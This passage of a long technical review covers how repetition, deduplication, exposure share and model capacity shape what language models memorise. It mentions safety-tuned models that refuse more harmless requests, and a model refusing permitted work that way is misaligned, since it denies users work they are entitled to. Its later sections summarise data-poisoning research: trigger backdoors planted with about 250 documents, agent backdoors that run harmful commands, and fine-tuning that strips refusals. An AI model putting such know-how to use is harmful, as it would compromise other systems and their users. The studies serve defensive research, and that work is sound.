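Fang and colleagues separated the two effects more clearly. They selected 138 billion tokens in different ways from a filtered 3.8-trillion-token dataset that still contained many duplicates, and trained 7-billion-parameter models on each selection.

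| How they selected the documents | Average score on 22 tasks |
|---|---|
| Kept or dropped each group of duplicates as a whole | 34.1 |
| Removed all duplicates, then sampled at random | 41.7 |
| Sampled at random without removing duplicates | 44.4 |
| Kept one copy of each document that had at least seven | 45.8 |
| Kept one copy of the documents that ranked best on both quality score and number of copies | 46.1 |

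The first selection scored worst because it kept many duplicates, which suggests training on repeated copies was harmful. The third was a small random sample, so it contained few repeats, but documents with many copies were more likely to be in it. It scored better than the second, which gave every document the same chance. The number of copies was therefore a useful sign of quality, even though training on all of them was a poor use of the data.

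Other tests of deduplication have also given mixed results. *DataComp-LM* (2024) reports that many duplicates remained in its main dataset without apparent harm. It suggests that either only large amounts of duplication hurt or aggressive removal also deletes many good documents. *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports that removing near-duplicate documents from an educational dataset lowered the average test score from 51.89 to 51.51. Removing repeated passages within documents but keeping one copy of each raised the score to 52.14, and varying the number of copies kept raised it to 52.92. These differences are small, but they also suggest that keeping one copy is not always best.

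### Deduplicating first and repeating good text afterwards

Other developers, like Reflection AI, remove duplicates and then decide how often to repeat what remains. *Olmo 3* (2025) removed 66 per cent of its web documents as exact copies and then 24 per cent of the rest as near-duplicates. It later repeated some of the remaining text, with a limit of 4 to 7 passes for each domain, according to Zuo and colleagues.

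Some developers record how many copies of a document they delete and use that number to set its exposure count. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues called this rehydration in *FineWeb2* (2025), a dataset covering more than 1,000 languages. For each language, they kept one document from every group of near-duplicates and recorded the group's size. They then repeated each document between one and ten times, based on its group's size and how often their quality filters rejected documents from groups of that size. In tests on nine languages, the benefit of deduplication varied widely, but rehydration helped even where deduplication had done little.

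A document with more copies does not always deserve more repeats, because the largest groups of duplicates are often spam or boilerplate. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a collection of European Portuguese text, therefore gives more weight to documents from larger groups but limits the weight for very large ones. Weights based on copies can't help a good document that was rare to begin with. If the only good explanation of what to do with a stray password appears on a single web page, that page will get extra exposures only if the developer also considers its content.

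## When repeated facts become usable knowledge

Training a model on a page more times is worthwhile only if the model can then use the information on it. The Hubble models could sometimes complete a biography with a detail but not give that detail when prompted with only the person's name. Paraphrasing narrowed this gap in the larger models. Experiments with invented people show why the gap occurs.

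### Reciting a fact and answering a question about it

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people and wrote each one a six-sentence biography with a birth date, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and place of work. They trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on all the biographies, fine-tuned them on questions and answers about half of the people, and tested them on questions about the other half. To answer correctly, a model had to combine the question-answering skill it learned in fine-tuning with facts it learned from the biographies.

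When each person had one fixed biography, the models could recite the details almost perfectly but answered only 9.7 per cent of the test questions. A model with 682 million parameters still failed after 1,350 passes. Varying the text helped far more than repeating it:

| Biographies of each person | Test questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One wording, one sentence order | 9.7% |
| Five wordings, one sentence order | 41% |
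| One wording, five sentence orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, shuffled sentences | 96.6% |

The model and training settings were the same in each row, so the gain came from variety and not from extra training.

With one fixed biography, the models scored 33 per cent on birth dates, their best result, and the birth date came directly after the name. To find out why position mattered, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to read each detail from the model's internal representation at different points in a biography. For the fixed biographies, a classifier could identify the employer nearly 100 per cent of the time at the word just before it, but only about 2 per cent of the time at earlier points. The model had linked the employer to the combination of preceding details, such as birth date, city and subject studied, and not to the person's name. A question contains only the name, so the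 model doesn't recall the employer. In models trained on five shuffled wordings, classifiers could read nearly all six details before any of them had appeared in the text.

When the researchers wrote several differently worded biographies for each person in one group and only one for each person in another, the model's answers about the second group improved too. Real corpora contain many well-documented people, so a fact that appears in only one wording may be easier to retrieve from a commercial model than one would expect from the 9.7 per cent figure.

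Adding questions to pretraining also worked. A model that trained on fixed biographies together with questions about half of the people correctly answered 86.6 per cent of the questions about the rest. But questions made up 80 per cent of the entries in that mixture, far more than in an ordinary corpus.

### Form and content in invented news

*FictionalQA*, the dataset of made-up events, tests the effect of variety on models already trained on English. Kirchenbauer and colleagues had GPT-4o invent the events and write about each one as news, social media posts, encyclopedia entries, corporate documents and blog posts. They fine-tuned Llama and Gemma models on batches in which 5 per cent of the samples were fiction and the rest ordinary web text. They tested the models only on questions that GPT-4o could not answer without the relevant document.

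The models' temporary improvement on held-back documents depended on this low exposure share. At 50 or 100 per cent, they appeared to memorize text verbatim without first showing this improvement.

The researchers distinguish factual memorization, which lets a model use a fact in new wording, from stylistic memorization, in which it learns the format and favourite phrases of the training documents. To separate the two, they left out either all the news articles or all the blog posts. The answers improved about as much as they did with all five styles, so the gain did not depend on one format. However, the models improved almost as much on events left out of training, so only a small part of the gain clearly reflects factual learning. The rest may come from features the documents and questions share, such as the kinds of names or details that GPT-4o tends to invent.

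### How many facts fit in a model

In a later part of the *Physics of Language Models* series, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how many bits of knowledge a model can store. A birth date chosen from 67,200 possibilities contains about 16 bits. If a model gives the true date a probability of one in four, it is missing 2 of those bits and has stored about 14. The details of one invented person, excluding the name, contain 47.6 bits. Capacity is the total number of bits stored divided by the number of parameters.

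The researchers trained models with 1 million to 500 million parameters on up to 10 million biographies, which were reworded at nearly every exposure. After 1,000 exposures to each person, the best models stored about 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. After 100 exposures, the best stored about 1. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 100 million parameters could hold the details of roughly 4 million people, and Mara Quill's seven digits (23 bits) would take up about 12 parameters.

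Capacity in this sense measures how much a model stores, even if the model can't use it. Models trained on one fixed biography per person stored only slightly less than 2 bits per parameter, but they could answer almost no questions using the stored facts. When the wording of the biographies varied, models could retrieve most of the stored facts after fine-tuning.

Network design mattered more for rarer facts. After 1,000 exposures to each fact, the GPT-2, Llama and Mistral designs stored about the same amount. After 100, GPT-2 stored about 1.3 times as much as the other two, mainly because Llama and Mistral contain a type of layer that takes longer to train.

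Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern with real facts about companies. They defined capacity as the largest number of facts a model could recall with at least 95 per cent accuracy. This test is stricter than counting bits, which gives credit for partial knowledge. Capacity grew in proportion to model size and levelled off at about 1,000 passes. With fewer than about 35 passes, the models accurately memorized almost nothing. They estimated that a model would need about a trillion parameters to store Wikidata, a public database of 15 billion facts, in 100 passes.

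Lu et al. also found that learning a fact in one direction doesn't teach a model the reverse. Training a model to name a company's legal representative, and to name the company given the representative, took up as much capacity as two unrelated sets of facts. A thousand exposures to "Quill's number is 555-0142" may therefore do little or nothing to help a model answer "Whose number is 555-0142?"

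### How facts build up and fade

Those models trained on almost nothing but facts, whereas in ordinary pretraining long stretches of other text separate one exposure from the next. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) inserted passages about invented people and places into the continued training of OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. Some passages appeared once, and others appeared ten times, 100 training steps apart, as exact copies or paraphrases. They tracked the probability of the right answer in the original sentence, in a reworded sentence, and in a sentence that combined several parts of the passage.

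Each exposure raised all three probabilities within a few dozen steps, and then they fell. The remaining fraction of the gain shrank roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps since the last exposure, so forgetting was fast at first and then slowed. Exact copies produced larger immediate gains than paraphrases, even on the reworded sentences, but those gains faded faster in models saved early or midway through training. By the end of the experiment, the gains from copies and paraphrases were about equal. In a model saved late in training, gains on the reworded sentences faded equally fast after copies and paraphrases, so paraphrasing did not always slow forgetting.

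The 7-billion-parameter model gained more from each exposure than the smaller one, but models saved later in training gained no more than those saved earlier. Huang and colleagues did find that later versions of Pythia memorized longer passages, but they tested an earlier period of training. Their last version had trained on about 168 billion tokens, while Chang et al.'s first had trained on about 170 billion. The ability to absorb new text may improve early in pretraining and then level off.

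Chang and colleagues conjectured from the forgetting curves that there is a learnability threshold. Each exposure builds on what remains of the gain from the last, so if the gap between exposures is long enough for the model to lose the whole gain each time, the gains never add up, however long training continues. They estimated the threshold by extending the fitted curves and did not test it by training models on facts spaced farther apart than the threshold.

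Too much repetition can also harm recall. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) reports training a 1-billion-parameter Llama model for 100 passes over documents with updated facts. Its factual recall peaked after three to five passes and then collapsed, while its loss on the documents kept falling or stayed low. The model barely learned facts about entities that had been rare in its original pretraining data.

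### Facts that stay unlearned after thousands of exposures

In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) tested whether enough exposures always lead to learning. They mixed invented biographies with educational web text and varied the share of tokens that came from the biographies. Each time a biography appeared, they shuffled its five sentences and chose each sentence's wording from five templates, so a lack of variety can't explain a failure to learn. They counted a fact as learned if the model could complete a sentence such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is" with the exact answer, which is an easier test than answering a question.

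The exposure counts in the next table are estimates based on the lengths of the runs. Guessing would be right about 0.4 per cent of the time.

| Model | Biographies | Exposure share | Exposures of each | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M parameters | 320,000 | 0.2 | 3,000 | near 0% |
| 70M parameters | 320,000 | 0.4 | 400 | 40% |
| 410M parameters | 1.28 million | 0.2 | 200 | near 0% |
| 410M parameters | 1.28 million | 0.3 | 75 | near 0% |
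| 410M parameters | 1.28 million | 0.4 | 100 | 80% |

The smaller model learned almost nothing from 3,000 exposures at a share of 0.2, but a good deal from 400 exposures at a share of 0.4. The larger model likewise learned less from 200 exposures at a lower share than from 100 at a higher one. We therefore can't predict whether a model will learn a fact from the exposure count alone.

For the 70-million-parameter model, accuracy rose steeply above the threshold rather than in a single jump. Average accuracy over three repeat runs was 0.8 per cent at a share of 0.25, 7 per cent at 0.3, 28 per cent at 0.35 and 58 per cent at 0.45. The researchers ran most of their other experiments only once because of the cost. The threshold also appeared in the loss, which changes smoothly, so it isn't an artefact of scoring only exact matches.

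Model size had a similar threshold. At a fixed share, accuracy stayed near zero as models got larger, then rose quickly to more than 60 per cent. Smaller shares required larger models.

If only the number of exposures mattered, halving the share would double the training needed to reach a given accuracy. The researchers' fitted curve for the 70-million-parameter model implies that cutting the share from 0.6 to 0.3 multiplied the required training by about 12. At 0.25, the model needed more than twice as much training as the curve predicted. Facts below the threshold may therefore be learnable in principle but take too long to learn in practice.

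Doubling the batch size, which doubles how often a fact appears in each update but not its share of the tokens, made little difference.

### The knapsack argument

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 70 million parameters could store 140 million bits, and the 320,000 biographies contain only about 15 million. Gu and colleagues explain why the model might still ignore the biographies by comparing training to packing a knapsack, where limited space goes to the items worth most per litre. Training reduces the average loss over all the data, so a fully trained model should use its limited capacity wherever one more bit lowers that average most.

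The following numbers are invented. A model can store 100 million bits. If it uses m million of them for web text, its loss on web text is

2 + 100/m

so each extra bit helps less than the one before. The biographies contain 10 million bits of facts. The model's loss on them is 0.3 if it stores none of the facts and zero if it stores them all, a drop of 0.03 per million bits.

Suppose biographies make up 20% of the training tokens. If the model uses all its capacity for web text, the average loss is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 2.46. If it stores the biographies instead, it has 90 million bits left for web text, and the average loss is 0.8 × 3.11 + 0.2 × 0 = 2.49, so ignoring every biography gives the lower loss.

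| Share of biographies | Loss if the model ignores the facts | Loss if it stores them all |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.46 | 2.49 |
| 0.3 | 2.19 | 2.18 |

At a share of 0.3, storing the facts is better. The best model stores none of them up to a share of 0.25 and all of them above about 0.29. The calculation doesn't include the number of passes, so further training wouldn't help a model below the threshold.

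A bigger model reaches the threshold at a smaller share. In a model with a capacity of 200 million bits, using the last 10 million for web text would lower the web-text loss by only about 0.03, compared with 0.11 in the smaller model. At a share of 0.2, the bigger model's average loss is 2.06 if it ignores the biographies and 2.02 if it stores them.

Gu et al. prove a general version of this result. Let M be the model's capacity, H the number of bits in the facts, r the exposure share of the biographies, and F(M) the lowest loss on web text that a model with capacity M can reach. The best model stores none of the facts if

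r × p / (1 − r) < −F′(M)

and all of them if

r × p / (1 − r) > −F′(M − H)

Here p is how often each fact comes up within the biographies, which is also how much the loss on them falls per bit stored. −F′ is how much one more bit would lower the loss on web text. If that loss follows a power law with exponent α, as it roughly does in practice, the lowest frequency at which a model will learn a fact falls as

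1 / M^(α+1)

The theorem assumes that training makes the best possible use of capacity, which real training only approximates, and that the biographies and web text share no information. Hernandez and colleagues used similar reasoning to explain why a model might give up general ability in order to memorize a heavily repeated tenth of its data, but in Gu et al.'s case that trade isn't worthwhile.

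### Competition or forgetting

Forgetting could also produce a threshold. Lowering the biographies' share of the training data lengthens the gap between exposures, which by Chang et al.'s account could stop the gains from each exposure from adding up. Gu et al.'s experiments change the share and the gap together.

An earlier experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li helps separate the two. They diluted a set of useful biographies by adding seven times as many tokens about 100 million other invented people, most of whom appeared at most once. The useful biographies still had 100 exposures each, but the capacity the models used for them fell by a factor of up to 20. When the added text instead described the same 1,000 people repeatedly, that capacity did not fall, although the useful biographies had the same number of exposures, share of the training data and gaps between exposures.

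The gap alone therefore doesn't determine what a model retains. The knapsack argument can't fully explain the 20-fold drop either, because storing facts about a person who appears once lowers the average loss much less than storing facts about someone who appears 100 times. Interference is a likelier cause. Unfamiliar facts keep producing large updates that disturb what the model has stored, while text about 1,000 familiar people soon produces very small updates.

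More exposures restored most of the lost capacity. With 1,000 exposures to each useful biography, capacity was only 1.3 times lower than after 100 exposures without the added text. By contrast, 3,000 exposures made almost no difference in Gu et al.'s experiment. One reason may be that ordinary web text is full of patterns worth storing, whereas facts about people who never reappear are not worth storing.

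Allen-Zhu and Li also found that putting a special token at the start of every useful biography reduced the loss from 20-fold to twofold. Adding "wikipedia.org" to the start of Wikipedia pages might work similarly, since the model can learn from its training data that text after this marker tends to be worth storing.

### Thresholds for procedures

Gu and colleagues found similar thresholds for two simple procedures. In one test, they replaced every document containing the word "slope" in a mathematics dataset with worked examples of finding the slope of a line between two points, using new coordinates each time. Accuracy stayed low until the mathematics dataset's share or the model's size passed a threshold, and then rose quickly. At a share of 0.4, a model answered 60 per cent of new problems correctly after training on less than 5 per cent of the possible problems, so it must have learned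 a method rather than memorized the answers.

In the other test, the model had to find the largest of 30 numbers by comparing them one at a time. The worked examples made up less than 0.02 per cent of the mathematics dataset. When that dataset supplied half of the training tokens, a 70-million-parameter model reached 60 per cent accuracy from fewer than 3,500 different examples.

These examples made up less than 0.01 per cent of the training tokens. A model of the same size had ignored biographies that made up 20 per cent. The knapsack argument accounts for the difference. A rule for comparing numbers takes few bits to store and lowers the loss on every example, while a birth date helps with only one person. A general rule can therefore have a much lower threshold than a collection of separate facts. The answers also spelled out every comparison in a fixed format, which makes the procedure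 easier to learn than one a model must infer from stories.

### Keeping fewer facts and repeating them more

By the same argument, a developer may sometimes be able to teach a model more facts by deleting some from the training data. In the invented example, removing half of the biographies while keeping their share of the training data at 0.2 halves the bits to store and doubles how often each remaining fact appears. Storing a million bits of facts then lowers the loss on the biographies by 0.06 instead of 0.03, which is enough to make storing them worthwhile.

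Gu et al. tested this with the 410-million-parameter model at a share of 0.2. They kept total training constant, so reducing the number of biographies increased the exposures to each one.

| Biographies kept | Approximate exposures of each | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1.28 million (all) | 50 | 0.4% |
| 800,000 | 80 | 1.2% |
| 720,000 | 90 | 39.8% |
| 640,000 | 100 | 37.5% |
| 320,000 | 200 | 23.5% |

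Accuracy appears to be measured over all 1.28 million people, including those whose biographies the researchers removed. That would explain why keeping a quarter of the people gave just under 25 per cent accuracy for every type of fact. If so, the model learned nearly all the facts about the people it was trained on when the researchers kept 320,000 of them, and about 70 per cent when they kept 720,000. When they kept 800,000, it learned almost none.

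Deleting facts also loses whatever the deleted texts contained, so the researchers tried another method on real Wikipedia biographies. They continued training a Pythia model on the biographies and ten paraphrases of each, and added very short versions that gave only a name, birth date and occupation, while keeping the total share at 0.1. When the short versions totalled 30 per cent of the original dataset's length, each fact appeared about three times as often, and the model learned about 20 times as many birth dates.

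Differences in training and testing may explain why short entries helped in Gu et al.'s experiments, while terse lists of facts helped least in *FictionalQA*. Kirchenbauer et al. trained some models on the lists alone, while Gu et al. added short entries to varied prose about the same people. Gu et al. also tested only whether the model could complete a sentence with a birth date. The short entries raised the frequency of each fact, and the prose may have supplied the variety needed to use it.

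### From small models to frontier models

Gu et al. ran their main experiments on models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They also found thresholds in models with 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, but in short runs on 1 or 2 billion tokens with at most 20,000 biographies. The biographies also made up a much larger share of the training data than such a source usually does. Wikipedia, for instance, supplies less than 0.1 per cent of the tokens in OLMo 2's pretraining data.

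The argument for applying the results to larger models depends on how the threshold, the lowest frequency at which a model still learns a biography, changes with model size. The researchers divided 10,000 biographies into groups with very different frequencies and measured the threshold for models of several sizes. It fell in inverse proportion to the number of parameters raised to the power 1.15, close to the theory's prediction of 1.28.

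In the 70-million-parameter runs, accuracy began to rise when each biography made up about one in a million training tokens. If the trend held for a model a thousand times larger, that threshold would be roughly 3,000 to 7,000 times lower. In a training run of 15 trillion tokens, a 100-token biography would then need only about 20 to 50 exposures. This figure could easily be wrong by a large factor because the trend comes from a narrow range of small models. Still, it suggests that frontier models need far smaller shares than those in Gu et al.'s experiments.

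Released models fit the trend loosely. Gu et al. tested several families, including Llama 2 and Gemma 2, on questions about Wikipedia topics, using page views to approximate how often a fact appears in training data. As in the other studies of rare-fact recall, larger models could answer questions about less popular topics, but the rate of improvement differed between families. Gu et al. used the overall trend to estimate that GPT-4o has 226 billion parameters, with a range from 39 billion to 1.3 trillion.

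Results on a different task also suggest that findings from controlled experiments can carry over to larger models. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) reports that OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion parameters learn to compare entities in the same phases as models in controlled experiments.

Invented biographies differ from real knowledge regardless of model size. Their details are all about equally hard to learn and are independent, so a model can't infer someone's university from their birthplace. Real facts often support one another. Lu et al. found that a model memorized more of a company's related details, such as its type and type code, when it trained on them together than when it trained on each separately. Gu et al. expect the threshold to be less visible in a mixed dataset such as Wikipedia, where each kind of fact may have its own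 threshold. A developer who measures only average accuracy on such a dataset could see steady improvement while the model still fails to learn many of the rarest facts.

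## How few examples can teach or undo a narrow behaviour

Gu and colleagues' smallest model ignored biographies that made up a fifth of its training data, even after thousands of exposures. Other researchers have taught much larger models a new behaviour with a few hundred documents scattered among hundreds of billions of tokens. Most of this evidence comes from research on data poisoning, in which an attacker adds documents to a model's training data to change its behaviour. The attacker usually wants to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger, such as an unusual phrase.

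### 250 documents at every size

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch to test whether a backdoor depends on the number of planted documents or on their share of the data. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase into the training data. They counted the backdoor as learned if the model produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text without it.

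Models of every size learned the backdoor from 250 documents, and none learned it from 100. The 250 documents totalled about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035 per cent of the training data for the standard 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016 per cent for the 13-billion-parameter model. Each document was different, so each had an exposure count of one, but the rule connecting the trigger to gibberish had 250 exposures.

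The researchers tried only three counts, so the number of examples a model needs could lie anywhere between 100 and 250. It could have more than doubled from the smallest model to the largest without the experiment detecting it. But if models needed a fixed share of the training data, the number would have had to grow 22-fold. Larger models might also learn from fewer examples, which could have offset the dilution. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because in the extra runs at the two smaller sizes, a fourfold difference in clean data had little effect on models of the same size.

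Fine-tuning gave similar results. Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present, and the number of examples it needed barely changed when they increased the other data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. They also trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch into German after a trigger. It needed between 50 and 90 examples to do so more than 80 per cent of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. In the formula they fitted to these results, making the dataset a hundred times larger adds only about five to the number needed, although they caution that other formulas could fit about as well. The learning rate had a much larger effect. Cutting it to a sixteenth raised the number needed from 20 to 90.

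### Spacing and later training

In the 13-billion-parameter run, one planted document appeared per billion tokens on average. The gaps between these documents were evidently short enough for the gains to add up, so they did not exceed the learnability threshold that Chang and colleagues conjectured.

Souly and colleagues tested shorter gaps by resuming the training of a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model and teaching it to switch into German after a trigger. The number of examples needed changed little whether they appeared in every batch, every second batch or every fifth. Packing more examples into each batch raised the number. The researchers suggest that the model needs a certain number of separate updates, and a batch produces only one update however many examples it contains. When whole batches consisted of planted examples, the model needed about four such batches, or roughly 4,000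 examples. The near-constant number therefore applies to examples spread thinly through the data.

Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor. The speed depended on how the researchers had arranged the planted examples, but they tested too few arrangements to find a pattern. In fine-tuning, training Llama on 100,000 clean examples after the planted ones almost eliminated the backdoor. Training that targeted the behaviour directly weakened it much faster. After about 100 examples of German questions answered in English, the backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo worked less than 30 per cent of the time.

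A backdoor from pretraining can also survive post-training. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models of three sizes on the same 100 billion tokens, of which planted documents made up 0.1 per cent. They then used clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer, and gave each agent 32 attempts at every test prompt. With a trigger that could occur in ordinary work, the model with 0.6 billion parameters ran a harmful command at least once on 13 per cent of prompts, compared with 52 per cent at 1.7 billion and 93 per cent at 4 billion. Without a trigger, the agents almost never ran the command.

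The planted documents in that experiment totalled 100 million tokens, more than 200 times as many as in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. The largest model still showed some effect when the share was 0.0005 per cent, or about 500,000 tokens. A few hundred documents may therefore be enough to make a model produce gibberish reliably, but not to teach it a more complex action that has to survive post-training.

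### Harmful and safe examples in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can also change behaviour without a trigger. *Safety at One Shot* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) recounts a 2023 finding by Qi and colleagues that ten harmful examples, each used five times, could undo the refusals of one of OpenAI's GPT models. The 2026 study repeated the damage on newer models, then tried to reverse it by training them on a single example of a refusal for ten passes. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each model answered.

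| Model | Before fine-tuning | After 100 harmful examples | After one refusal, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5 | 95.5 | 0.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6 | 98.5 | 16.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 12.1 | 98.8 | 10.0 |

One refusal was also enough after training on 1,000 harmful examples. The researchers used an algorithm to choose it from 256 candidates, and the choice affected the result. In an older Llama model, a general refusal to help bypass security reduced harmful answers from 95 per cent to zero, but a refusal about malware reduced them only to 16 per cent.

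All these models had learned to refuse before the harmful fine-tuning, so the single example may have restored a behaviour the model still stored. Teaching a model to refuse for the first time seems to take more examples. In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, apparently the version without chat training, for three passes over 20,000 ordinary instructions and a varying number of randomly chosen safety examples. They then tested it with prompts designed to get harmful answers.

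| Safety examples added | Share of all examples | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | about 58% |
| 50 | 0.2% | 51% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 39% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 14% |
| 500 | 2.4% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 4.8% | 7% |

Most of the benefit came from the first 250 examples. Choosing better examples helped too. With 150 chosen at random, the model gave harmful answers to 27 per cent of the prompts, compared with 20 per cent when all 150 were refusals spread across different kinds of harmful requests.

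Larger numbers of safety examples also made the model refuse more harmless requests, as Bianchi and colleagues had found in the work Pham et al. built on. *DataRx* (2026) reports that a few safety examples from one dataset made a model much safer, but a larger proportion sometimes made it less safe again.

Pham and colleagues kept the ordinary data fixed, so the count and share of safety examples rose together. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a report on a small Brazilian Portuguese model, comes closer to separating the two. Its developers increased the number of refusal examples but not the amount of general data, whose share fell from about 49 per cent to 11 per cent. Unnecessary refusals nearly doubled. Restoring the share of general data while keeping the refusal examples removed most of the increase. The comparison used only 34 test prompts, but it suggests that how readily a model refuses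 depends on the balance of its training data as well as the number of refusals.

### Claims that a few good examples can reverse broad misconduct

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad conduct, such as writing insecure code, can make it misbehave in unrelated situations, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that, in datasets of 6,000 examples, the effect appeared once the share of bad examples reached somewhere between 25 and 75 per cent. That is far above the shares that planted a backdoor, but because the dataset size was fixed, the number of bad examples rose with their share, so the result can't show which one matters. In the same study, 35 training steps on correct health advice almost reversed the effect, leaving 0.5 per cent of answers misaligned.

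Such quick recoveries may be partly an artefact of answer length. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice and then on sound advice. About 40 sound examples seemed to undo the effect of the risky advice, and the model resisted a second round of it. But the sound answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers matched their lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared. The model had probably responded to the length of the answers as well as their content, so a few good examples can appear more effective than they are.

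The number of bad examples doesn't reliably predict how misaligned a model becomes. According to *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), removing a fifth of the bad examples lowered the rate of misaligned answers by 5 percentage points or raised it by 10, depending on which fifth the researchers removed.

### When clean data strengthens a behaviour

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, November 2026) reported cases where clean data made the effect of planted examples much stronger, although one would expect it to weaken the effect or leave it unchanged. The researchers told the model Qwen3-8B to respond only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, but a model can sometimes pick up a trait from another copy of itself through unrelated text, which is called subliminal learning. They then fine-tuned a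 fresh copy of the model on these lists and asked it ordinary questions.

| Lists written under the German instruction | Ordinary lists for other users | German answers to prompts that mention Michael |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | 0% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 72% |
| 100,000 | 0 | 4% at most |

Prompts without the name Michael got no German answers. Longer training on the 5,000 lists alone had no effect, so the extra training steps don't explain the result. When the researchers kept the total at 30,000 lists, German answers were most common when 30 per cent of the lists were planted and absent when all or none were.

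The effect also appears without subliminal learning. In another experiment, the researchers taught the model to use obsolete bird names in conversations with a user named Michael. Training on such names can lead a model to write like someone from the nineteenth century. The model did so in 8 per cent of its answers to Michael after 600 planted examples, and in 72 per cent after the researchers added 20,000 examples in which other users were given current bird names. An image classifier whose training data included mislabelled digits showed a similar change.

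Clarke and colleagues explain this as a problem of attribution. If every list comes from a conversation with Michael, the model can associate German either with his name or with lists of numbers. Training favours the lists, because they are a much larger feature of the text than a name. Ordinary conversations contain no lists, so the model answers them in English. If training also includes ordinary lists for other users, the model can learn that lists don't predict German and associate German with the name instead.

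A simple regression model expresses this in a formula for the fraction of the trait that appears when someone uses the trigger:

L = 1 / [1 + c/p + c/(a + qn)]

Here p is the number of planted examples, n is the number of clean ones, and q is how closely the clean examples resemble the planted ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c describe how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. The paper's illustrative values are a = 50 and c = 1,500. With these values, 5,000 planted examples alone give L = 0.03, and adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to 0.76. With the same clean examples but only 100 planted ones, L would be 0.06.

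As the amount of clean data grows, L approaches 1/(1 + c/p), which depends only on the number of planted examples. The formula therefore implies that a minimum number of planted examples is needed, however much clean data there is. In the German experiment, this minimum was about 500.

The clean data also had to resemble the planted data. The German answers disappeared when the researchers replaced the ordinary lists with general instructions, and also when they removed the names from every example. But the formula doesn't cover every case. One model, Gemma 3 4B, learned the backdoor from 50,000 planted examples without any clean data. And when planted examples became so rare that an average batch contained less than one, adding more clean data weakened the effect. The researchers tested language models only by fine-tuning two small ones, so the results don't show that the same thing happens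 in pretraining.

### Why the count decides in some cases and the share in others

Clean data doesn't strengthen every behaviour, and some depend on the share of planted examples. In *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026), which gave models a general preference without a trigger, 2,000 planted examples in a dataset of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 in a dataset of 10,000, both 40% of the data. General damage to a model also grows with the share of bad data. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026), models trained on partly corrupted text got worse at predicting clean text, roughly in proportion to a power of the corrupted share. The next table compares these findings with the earlier results on inserted text.

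| What the model had to learn | What the researchers changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | Up to 22 times as much data, with larger models | 250 documents were always enough |
| German after a trigger, in fine-tuning | 100 times as much data | 50 to 90 examples were always enough |
| A preference without a trigger | Twice as much data | Equal shares had equal effects |
| Exact passages, in the Hubble models | 5 times as much data | The same count led to weaker recall |
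| 320,000 biographies | Share of 0.2 or 0.4 | 3,000 exposures failed at the lower share, and 400 partly worked at the higher |

One possible explanation is that other training data counteract some behaviours but not others. A reader of *phantom transfer and the basic science of data poisoning*, a blog post by Draganov and colleagues, suggested that clean examples counteract a general preference because each one shows the model behaving without it. Clean text rarely contains an unusual trigger, so it doesn't contradict a backdoor. This is a conjecture, since the experiments being compared differ in behaviour, model and stage of training. The rule about passwords has no distinctive trigger, so other training data might counteract it, for example stories in which people find passwords and use them.

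A lack of competition can't be the whole explanation. Gu and colleagues' models failed to learn biographies of invented people when these made up a small share of the training data, even though each name was a distinctive cue and ordinary web text never contradicted the biographies. Rarer triggers also don't always work better. In Hu and colleagues' largest model, a trigger that could occur in ordinary work succeeded on 93 per cent of prompts, compared with 10.5 per cent for a string of rare symbols. Some of that gap may be due to differences in how the tests presented the two triggers.

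The amount of information that a model has to store probably matters more. The 320,000 biographies contain about 15 million bits of separate facts, whereas a backdoor is one rule that helps the model predict every planted document. By the knapsack argument, the backdoor can therefore be worth more per bit stored. Suppose that storing all the biographies lowers the loss on them by 0.3 per token, and that they make up a fifth of the data. The gain per bit is

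0.2 × 0.3 / 15,000,000 = 4 × 10⁻⁹

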